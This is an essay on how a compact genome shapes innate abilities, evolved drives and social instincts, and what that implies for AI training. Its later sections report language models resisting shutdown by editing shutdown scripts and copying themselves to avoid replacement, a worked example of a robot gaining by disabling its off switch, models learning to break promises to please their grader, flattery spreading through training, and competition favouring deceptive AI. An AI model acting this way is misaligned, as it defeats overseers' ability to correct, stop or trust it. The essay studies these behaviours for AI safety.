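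The human genome must therefore contain rules. The wiring rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size, and other rules make a growing axon attach to cells with particular molecules on their surface. With a learning rule, experience determines the connections. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. The instruction is very short but can produce a very elaborate network.

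### Abilities present at birth

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, although a small genome might suggest that animals are born with little more than a capacity to learn. Colts walk within hours and spiders hatch ready to hunt, which leaves almost no time for learning. Natural selection should favour such innate abilities. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning is useful when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

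Early ability could still come from very fast learning, so the best evidence that an ability is innate comes from experiments that prevent learning. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, and their pups do so even when raised by deer mice, which dig simpler burrows. This rules out copying their foster parents. Lachi, Huang and colleagues describe a stricter test in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, in which researchers blocked all neural activity in developing fish. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond properly to what they saw.

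Zador acknowledges that humans are an outlier because we spend so long learning. The genome often seems to supply a framework that experience fills in. For example, rat pups form place cells the first time they explore outside the nest, but which cell represents which place depends on where they go.

### A small network that writes a large one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used two artificial networks to test how so few rules could produce a brain that works before it has learned anything. The large network stands for the brain and does a task. The small one stands for the genome and generates the large one's weights. Each unit in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark a neuron's surface. The small network receives the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the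 connection between them.

The aim is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where G is the small network, E₀(G) is the large network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the amount of information in the small network, and λ sets the price of that information. In practice, the researchers fixed the size of the small network and then reduced the error. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the procedure was:

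1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as its size allows.
3. Use the small network to generate a complete new set of weights for the large one.
4. Return to the brief training with these weights, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

What the large network learns in one cycle carries over to the next only if the small network can express it. The table shows how well the large network did on digits and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object before any further training.

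| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights is 10% accurate on either task. At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so the small network had encoded how the units connect, not just the typical size of a weight.

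These ratios are far below the brain's 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that labelling each of N units takes only log₂ N binary digits, so the smallest possible genome grows very slowly with the size of the brain. That is encouraging, but the smallest genome that can tell the neurons apart may be much smaller than one that makes them do something useful. The results for photographs suggest that networks for harder tasks compress less well.

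Unlike evolution, the method also uses gradients and passes on what each generation has learned. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes an experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that avoids this objection. It used an evolutionary search to set the odds of a connection between each pair of cell types, and the resulting networks of spiking units could control movement without any learning.

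### What survives compression

Shuvaev and colleagues expected compression to help with new tasks by keeping what is generally useful and discarding the rest. It didn't help in their first test, where they used the small network trained on digits to set the initial weights of a network that had to recognise items of clothing. That network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights. They suspect digits are so easy to recognise that the network trained on them never had to learn anything general about images.

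Photographs gave better results. A network compressed on photographs of animals and vehicles then learned house numbers in about one pass through the data, compared with 20 from random weights. But copying all the uncompressed weights worked equally well. Compression had an advantage only when the researchers transferred just the early layers. When they transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with compression and 4.8 with a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers are specific to the original objects.

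In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned reward for running forward and lost a little for using force. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. When the controller was compressed 4.9-fold, all the cheetahs ran conventionally. The researchers then raised gravity by 50%. The compressed controllers started badly but recovered within several hundred attempts, while direct copies of uncompressed ones took much longer because they first had to unlearn their odd gaits. Fu and colleagues obtained natural gaits by penalizing a robot's energy use, but here both kinds of cheetah were penalized for force, so the difference came from the compression. The learning curves are based on only four training runs, though.

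A bottleneck doesn't necessarily make a network learn faster. On photographs, the compressed networks started further along the learning curve than the others but then followed the same curve. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that, in a different model, evolved starting structure sped up learning about tenfold without improving performance before learning. Initial performance and learning speed are evidently separable, and evolution could select for either.

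### Repeating the same wiring

A short description can specify a large network if the network repeats the same part many times. The auditory and visual areas of the cortex have quite similar wiring, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small code affects this kind of repetition.

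Their networks received a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the last n digits contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to some limit. Each time a network mastered the current limit, the researchers raised it by one and added another module of 20 to 80 units. The wiring inside each module was an exact copy of the first. The connections from one module to the next could differ, and the researchers produced them in two ways. Ordinary training adjusted each of these connections separately. In the other version, a small network g generated the weight from unit i to unit j of module m as

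W_ij(m) = g(i, j, m)

and training adjusted only g.

Both versions learned the task, but the connections into different modules were much more alike with generated weights (average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90) than with ordinary training (0.05 to 0.14). A second memory task gave similar results. Ordinary training can evidently solve the same small problem differently each time it occurs, while a small code favours reusing one solution.

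The researchers built in the modules, so the experiment doesn't explain why brains have them. The need to limit wiring is another possible explanation. Networks with generated weights also withstood random changes to their connections better, at least when the modules were small. That comparison is less reliable, because the changes were the same size for both versions even though their weights differed in scale.

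A genome that describes types of neuron can also leave the individual connections to chance. In Lachi and colleagues' model, the genome lists only the average and spread of the connection weights for each pair of types. With 1,000 neurons of 10 types, 200 numbers describe a million possible connections. Random wiring worked better than exact wiring at high compression and worse at low compression. It also made every network different. When the researchers generated 100 controllers for a four-legged body from one genome and tested them on both normal and lengthened legs, some did far better than others. In a changing environment, this variety makes it more likely that some individuals will cope.

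### Can genes refer to ideas?

If the genome can't list connections, it may not be able to list what people want either. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues this in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). People learn the concept of death during their lives, and the neurons and code that represent it vary from person to person. The genome, which is fixed before this learning happens, can specify a circuit that receives signals from a predictable place, such as the nerve cells leaving the eye, but not one that fires whenever a person thinks about death. Turner concludes that the fear of death, like concern for family or a dislike of cheats, must develop from simpler inborn parts, such as crude sensory detectors, rewards and the settings of the brain's learning systems.

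This argument concerns the genome's access to thoughts more than its size. A circuit for detecting thoughts of death might need very little DNA if those thoughts always occurred in the same part of the brain. Turner replies that their location depends on experience. In people born blind, areas of the cortex take on very different jobs, so a circuit wired to the place where sighted people represent the concept of a person would fail to detect it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. Turner estimates about a 3% chance that the genome directly detects several interesting kinds of thought.

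Behaviour genetics seems to count against this view, and *The heritability of human values* uses it to criticise the wider theory that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. If differences in values are heritable, genes must influence values somehow. But genes could do so without encoding the values themselves, by changing how strongly a person feels a reward or how quickly they learn. Mathematical skill is also heritable, though nobody thinks the genome encodes mathematical knowledge.

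People also easily mistake learned traits for inborn ones. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a 1966 study of 16 societies, American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. The researchers suggested that growing up among square corners creates the illusion.

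Readers of Turner's essay proposed several ways around the problem. In one, the genome describes a concept by rough examples, then attaches a reaction to whichever neurons respond most strongly to them, wherever those neurons are. Turner thinks that schemes like this sound plausible but would probably fail in practice, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that brains use one.

Another reader pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing moving nearby, which is nearly always its parent, and soon learns to recognise that parent. It can also attach itself to a person by mistake. Turner accepts that imprinting happens but doesn't count it as access to a learned concept, since the inborn circuit responds only to what the chick sees.

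The most serious objection is that evolution could connect the cortex to much older circuits, which already regulated hunger and responses to danger. A cortex that learns to predict signals from the body will learn to associate an armed stranger with a racing heart. On this view, the genome doesn't have to locate the concept of danger, because learning has already linked that concept to the body's response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract ideas.

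### How an inborn alarm could latch on to a concept

The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes works out a mechanism of this kind in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and amygdala and starts with no knowledge of the world, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies. His central claim, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises it, is that all human motives ultimately come from fairly simple circuits in the steering part.

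Take the fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector for small things that skitter, and when it fires, the person feels a jolt of alarm. Meanwhile, a predictor in the learning part receives activity from the cortex and learns to forecast the alarm. A minimal version would forecast

r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the activity of some learned concept, and after every encounter it would change each weight by

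Δwᵢ = α(r − r̂)xᵢ

where r is the alarm that actually occurred. Suppose that only the concept "spider" is active (x = 1), that the alarm is 1 and that α is 0.5. The forecast for "spider" rises from 0 to 0.5 after one encounter, 0.75 after two and 0.88 after three. Byrnes proposes that a strong enough forecast can set off the alarm by itself. The person then shudders on hearing that there is a spider behind them, although the detector has seen nothing.

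The genome doesn't have to specify where the brain stores the concept of a spider, because the predictor learns which brain activity accompanies the alarm. It could easily learn the wrong activity, such as a daydream that the spider interrupted. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider and allowing the predictor to learn only while attention is on what the eyes see.

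Byrnes uses the same parts, with some additions, to explain social drives such as compassion and the wish for status, but is much less sure of those details than of the account of spiders. The account is consistent with Turner's premise, since no inborn circuit reads the learned concept directly. But it weakens the conclusion that the genome has little control over what people care about, because genes can make nearly everyone react to the same concept as long as a crude cue usually accompanies it.

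A fear of death would be harder for the genome to specify, because no sight or sound reliably marks death. Small children often have to hear from adults that a dead person isn't just asleep or far away, which would be odd if the genome specified a fear of death. A defender of Turner's argument in the same discussion explains more simply that people avoid death because it would prevent everything else they want. That reason doesn't depend on genes, so it could apply equally to an AI system with goals.

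### What AI models inherit

The code that defines a language model's design and training is also short and would fit into a genome many times over, but the trained weights would not fit. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, about 270 times the capacity of the human genome, and developers can use all of them as the starting point for the next version. Zador notes this difference between animals and transfer learning, in which training on a new task starts with weights trained on an old one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives the fact that each animal's learning is lost at death as a reason to distrust comparisons between evolution and AI training.

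When developers change a model's design, they often have to start again from random weights. They can still reuse the training data and add text that the old model wrote, and neither has to be small. AI does have some similar constraints. One popular finetuning method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a compact correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction might consist of two narrow tables with 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than the original. This limits what finetuning can add, but the finetuned model still inherits all the original weights.

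Without a bottleneck, there is less reason to expect a model to solve similar problems with the same internal circuit, and Hamidi's ordinary networks did not. Some repetition will remain because engineers build it into the design. Many vision networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and language models apply the same weights to every token. A model still has room to store separate solutions where its design doesn't require sharing.

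Inborn fears that respond to simple cues should also weaken in AI. Natural selection couldn't specify the concept of a spider, so it had to use a cue such as a skittering shape, which can frighten people even when they know it is harmless. AI developers can wait until a model has learned a concept and then work with the concept itself. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues located emotion concepts inside a trained model and changed its choices by strengthening them. A grader that understands text can also reward or punish answers according to their meaning. A language model may still write fearfully about spiders because people do, but the meaning of the text would trigger that response. Careless rewards can also reintroduce crude cues, as when raters prefer long answers and the model becomes wordy.

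Copies of one model should not have the inborn differences that people have, because they start with identical weights. Even two people with the same genome have differently wired brains, partly because so much of brain development depends on chance.

Acquired habits, however, should last longer in AI than in people. A child doesn't inherit a fear of dogs that a parent learned from being bitten, because the fear isn't recorded in the genome. Shuvaev's simulated cheetahs with uncompressed networks kept their strange gaits when moved to stronger gravity. Similarly, a language model that starts from its predecessor's weights can inherit bad habits along with skills, and keep those habits until further training removes them.

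## Drives and social instincts left by natural selection

A tendency spreads through a population if people who have it raise even slightly more children than others do and those children inherit it. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a tendency that raises the number of surviving children by 1%, and that each child takes after one parent. The odds that a random person has the tendency then grow by 1% per generation, so about half the population has it after some 700 generations, or roughly 17,000 years.

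Natural selection has left people with many evolved priors, which are tendencies present before learning. These tendencies helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they wanted descendants. Someone who backed away from cliffs and snakes was more likely to live long enough to have children, and someone who cared about rank was more likely to get food and mates. The genome can't easily encode an idea such as death, so selection probably produced the fear of death through simpler fears.

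### Relatives and favours

Helping others seems harder to explain, since it uses up food and time that the helper could spend on their own children. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that relatives share genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the relatives it helps. Selection favours an act of help when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the receiver, both counted in surviving children. The relatedness r is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

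Suppose that sharing food in a famine reduces the giver's expected number of children by 0.2 (c) and increases the receiver's by 0.5 (b). Selection favours sharing with a relative when rb > c, where r is their relatedness. It therefore favours sharing with a full sibling, for whom rb is 0.25, but not with a half-sibling, for whom it is 0.125. For an unrelated person r is zero, so selection favours sharing only if it brings the giver something in return. If the receiver later returns a favour of the same size with probability w, selection favours sharing when wb > c, which here means that w is above 40%. Gratitude, a memory for cheats and concern for one's reputation all help to keep w high.

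Natural selection acts only on inherited differences. If every copy of a language model has the same weights, helping another copy can't make one inherited tendency more common than another. Hamilton's rule therefore doesn't predict that copies would make great sacrifices for one another, even though they are more alike than identical twins.

### Helpless infants

Human babies need years of care, and Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd argued in 2016 that this helped to make people intelligent. A baby with a large brain has to be born early, before its head outgrows the birth canal, and a baby born early is more helpless. Keeping a helpless baby alive takes intelligent parents, who need large brains. In Piantadosi and Kidd's mathematical model, a larger head makes birth more dangerous, and an earlier birth makes childhood more dangerous unless the parents are intelligent. Under some conditions,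 selection for intelligent parents leads to larger brains and earlier births, which strengthens the selection for intelligence, so intelligence keeps rising over the generations.

Piantadosi and Kidd also compared primates, using the age of weaning to measure how long infants stay dependent. Weaning age was a particularly strong predictor of adult intelligence. Primates that wean late also differ in many other ways, such as how long they live, so the comparison supports the theory but doesn't show what caused what.

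Human intelligence and parental care may have evolved together, each reinforcing the other. AI models became capable without this loop, and no model has had to keep a less capable one alive in order to leave copies of itself. An intelligent AI therefore may not be inclined to look after the weak, even if that inclination seems natural in any intelligent being.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

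In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors because intelligence helped individuals rise in their group and have more offspring. But intelligence, like horns, is a means to dominance and doesn't create the drive for it. Survival instincts come from natural selection, which AI systems didn't go through, so they conclude that these systems will pursue whatever goals people set.

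Other clever animals offer some evidence that intelligence doesn't always bring a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete. However, the inference that AI will lack this wish because natural selection didn't shape it fails if the wish has another source.

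Steve Omohundro had described another source in 2008. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Suppose that a robot values only finishing a task, which is worth 1, and that there is a probability q that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch takes effort worth k. Leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − q on average and disabling it is worth 1 − k, so the robot does better by disabling it whenever

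q > k

A robot can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without fearing death. If completing its task is worth 1, the chance of shutdown is 20%, and preventing shutdown takes an effort of 0.05, the robot gains 0.15 on average by preventing it. Money, computing power and influence are likewise useful for many goals, and this overlap is called instrumental convergence.

In an online exchange about the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed the point with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that evolved creatures have drives that apply in every situation and come with a sense of self, whereas a program's goals are narrow and depend on context. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs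 Aren’t* adds that developers can make those goals conditional and keep control of them from outside. LeCun's reply is a good one for a chatbot that answers one question, but it is weaker for an agent with an open-ended job, since the reason to stay on lasts as long as the job does.

Developers might also remove an AI's reason to protect itself. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in a ten-step run, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a five-step one, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid a shutdown at step five. The training reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which teaches it to choose between lengths at random. A system can therefore have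 goals without a reason to protect itself, though developers have to train it that way.

### Models that resist shutdown

Some language models have resisted shutdown or replacement in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that their computer was about to shut down. Some edited the shutdown script to keep working, and a few did so even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* describes a test by Apollo Research, which checks models for dangerous behaviour. In that test, OpenAI's models tried to copy themselves to another drive to avoid being replaced by a more obedient model. Results in the 2025 and 2026 tests varied a good deal with the model and the wording of its instructions.

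According to Futurism, these models probably reproduced patterns in their training data and followed their instructions badly, and comparing their behaviour with biological survival drives would be a mistake. Human text does contain many depictions of machines fighting for their lives. Researchers at Google DeepMind thought confusion was the more likely explanation, because the resistance they studied disappeared when the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. Reinforcement learning may also teach models to get around obstacles by rewarding them for finishing tasks.

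These explanations predict different things. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task should stop resisting when the task is done. If it is imitating stories, its resistance should depend on how closely the situation resembles one. A survival drive like the human one would persist after the task ended and in situations unlike a story, and wording a request more clearly wouldn't normally remove it. The evidence so far therefore counts against a general survival drive. This gives operators limited reassurance, because a model can still disable the shutdown script to finish a maths problem.

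### Empathy as reuse of one's own brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, distinguishes empathy from sympathy in the 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*. He uses "empathy" to mean a way of predicting other people. A brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch, but each of us has a very similar brain and can put it into a similar state to see what it does. A sympathetic person also feels something of what the other person feels, and is rewarded or hurt by it.

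Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy may have begun with relatives, whose wishes usually related to their own survival and reproduction, and then extended to allies. Vampire bats reciprocate in one specific way, by sharing blood with colony members who have shared with them. Wincing when a friend winces is more general, because it discourages a person from hurting the friend in any way. Selection could also produce this response easily. Human brains already copied other people's states to predict them, and it was a short step for those copied states to feel good or bad.

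On this argument, an AI doesn't need the first step, because it can model a person as a separate object, the way people model the weather. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and treats people as machines whose buttons it has to press in the right order. It might display a smile because smiles make people cooperate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in 2025, around the publication of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sympathy came from particular circumstances of human evolution, and AI training doesn't repeat them.

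*Against empathy-by-default* quotes and rejects the argument that empathy should arise in any system that learns what is rewarding. According to this argument, the system can't experience every situation, so it has to learn a reward model, which estimates the reward in new situations from the ones it knows. The model would then estimate a low reward for another person's injury if it looked similar to the system's own.

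A small predictor shows what each side has right. Let the forecast of pain be

r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if anybody is injured and x₂ is 1 if the injured person is oneself. A learner that starts with both weights at zero and knows only its own injuries, which hurt by 1, ends up with 0.5 for each weight. It then forecasts a pain of 0.5 when someone else is injured, which is a kind of empathy. But each time it watches an injury and feels nothing, the forecast is wrong and the weights change. Only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 fit both kinds of experience. Empathy that comes from generalising will therefore fade unless something protects it, for example an inborn circuit that makes other people's pain actually unpleasant. Selection could provide such a circuit, so this reply ends up closer to Yudkowsky's position than it first appears.

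Language models give a better reason for doubt, because they first learn to predict people and then become assistants with largely the same weights. When Sofroniew and colleagues derived emotion vectors from stories about fictional characters, those vectors also influenced which activities the model itself preferred. Representations of other people's feelings therefore affected the model's own choices, a step Yudkowsky thought an AI had no reason to take. A trained network uses shared weights for nearly everything, whereas Yudkowsky assumed in his 2009 essay that an AI could run a separate program for each mind it wanted to predict. He also wrote that happiness belongs to reinforcement learning and not to machines that calculate the best action, and developers do train language models with reinforcement learning.

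None of this guarantees kindness. The same text contains cruelty, and the vectors included hostility as well as bliss. Predicting feelings well doesn't require kindness, since con artists are good at it.

### Building in maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. A baby and its mother were the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The proposal rests on the assumption that AI won't develop such care on its own, as we would expect if the care came from kin selection and long childhoods. Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to build it into AI.

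The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A mother makes many decisions for her child, and few adults would want to live that way permanently. LeCun was more sympathetic. He called the idea a simpler version of one of his own, in which engineers build fixed objectives, such as empathy and submission to humans, into a system's design.

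Under Hamilton's rule, parents care mainly for their own young, which is a poor pattern for a system that serves everybody. Parents also respond to crude cues such as crying, and a parent who wanted only to stop hearing the crying could wear earplugs without helping the baby. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the same danger in AI systems. A system that learns its reward function too exactly will exploit the errors in it, and if the reward includes human approval, the system might obtain that approval by force.

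Developers can reward considerate behaviour more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used realistic situations from health, science and education to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas they had trained on, and the gains held up when people tried to undermine them. Training models to be considerate therefore looks feasible, but the benchmarks measure behaviour, and a model that cared only about its score could behave the same way.

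### Traits that spread without a reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, so anything else that those answers have in common becomes more probable too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, T its average over all the model's answers, and ω the factor by which one update changes an answer's probability. Then

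ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. The second term measures changes in the trait score of an existing answer. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones contain flattery. An update makes every correct answer 10% more probable and every wrong one 10% less. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to

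0.5 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 51%

although the grader checked only correctness. If the pattern continued, hundreds of such updates would make a large difference.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simple program with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs. A trait that was not part of the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. They then trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, which was right from 10% to 90% of the time, and the reward depended only on the correct answer. The equation closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model. We should expect this match because the equation is true by definition and the researchers calculated ω from the model after each update, so the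 equation accounts for a change that has already happened.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast from the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. In each batch, a behaviour gains

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of attempts that contain it, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 gains as much as one in 20% of attempts with an advantage of 0.05. Using both numbers predicted later behaviour better than using the starting share alone, and the report compares predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs. A rare habit can therefore take over if it scores well enough, while a habit that never occurs gives training nothing to select.

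### Siding with the grader

Working out what the grader rewards is a habit that nearly always scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal the habit, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend act the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

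They therefore gave copies of the model opposite beliefs. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and later found that it needed the tool to finish a coding job. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that gaps between percentages near 50% can be compared fairly with gaps near 0% or 100%.

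| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one case the late model recalled that the leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure, decided that the grader wouldn't pass an honest refusal, and broke its promise.

Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Each test gave conflicting preferences to two of four sources: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the model favored the grader more as training went on, while the balance between the other three changed little, so greater suggestibility doesn't explain the trend. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. Separately, a version of the open model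 gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the documents may have changed its beliefs less.

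*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out the leading theory of why such habits spread. It breaks the change in a trait down into separate training pressures that researchers can measure individually. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work on every kind of task. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that suits only one kind gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice, but over 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. The habit of asking what the grader will check can be practised in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

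*Physics of RL*, which presents a toy model behind this work, explicitly assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also treats getting better at a task and getting better at pleasing its grader as unrelated, although a reader objected that the second may be worthless without the first. It leaves out penalties on long reasoning, which could discourage an AI from thinking about its grader at all.

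Natural selection left people with drives that used to correlate with having children. Reinforcement learning can leave models with tendencies that correlated with high scores, and a model may keep them after the scoring stops. These tendencies are unlikely to include fear or attachment to family, but they may well include eagerness to please.

### Selection in the market

Developers and customers also choose between whole models. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this amounts to natural selection, which requires only variation, inheritance and differences in success. Companies release many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that people use. A company that lets its AI act with little supervision may outcompete one that checks every step, so competition could favour systems that gain influence, resist replacement and deceive when deception helps them. LeCun and Zador's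 reassurance would then fail, because it assumes that AI does not go through natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* treats this argument and instrumental convergence as separate replies to them.

An essay on the site Human Progress raises the main objection, which is that people domesticate AI. Developers keep the models that are cooperative and safe, much as people bred dogs to be friendly while wolves that had to survive in the wild stayed fierce. The essay still advises against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition.

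Domestication is the better comparison for now, since people decide which models to copy. But Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's observation that anyone who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal by accident. Customers select for traits they notice, including charm. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. GPT-4o's manner helped prolong its use, and this did not require the model to have a survival drive.

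What selection by users favours depends on what they reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent whose copies choose between two aims, one of which is finishing the task. In a simple case, users reward the task in a share p of generations and the other aim in the rest, every rewarded copy leaves two copies, and the others leave none. If a share f of the copies pursues the task, the population grows in the long run by a factor per generation of

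(2f)ᵖ × (2(1 − f))¹⁻ᵖ

which is largest at f = p. With p = 0.8, a population that pursues the task 80% of the time grows by 21% per generation, and an even split only holds steady. One that always pursues the task dies out the first time users want something else. Selection here favours a balance that matches people's own habits, with no pull towards selfishness. The model assumes, however, that the agents can't influence what people reward, and a persuasive assistant could.
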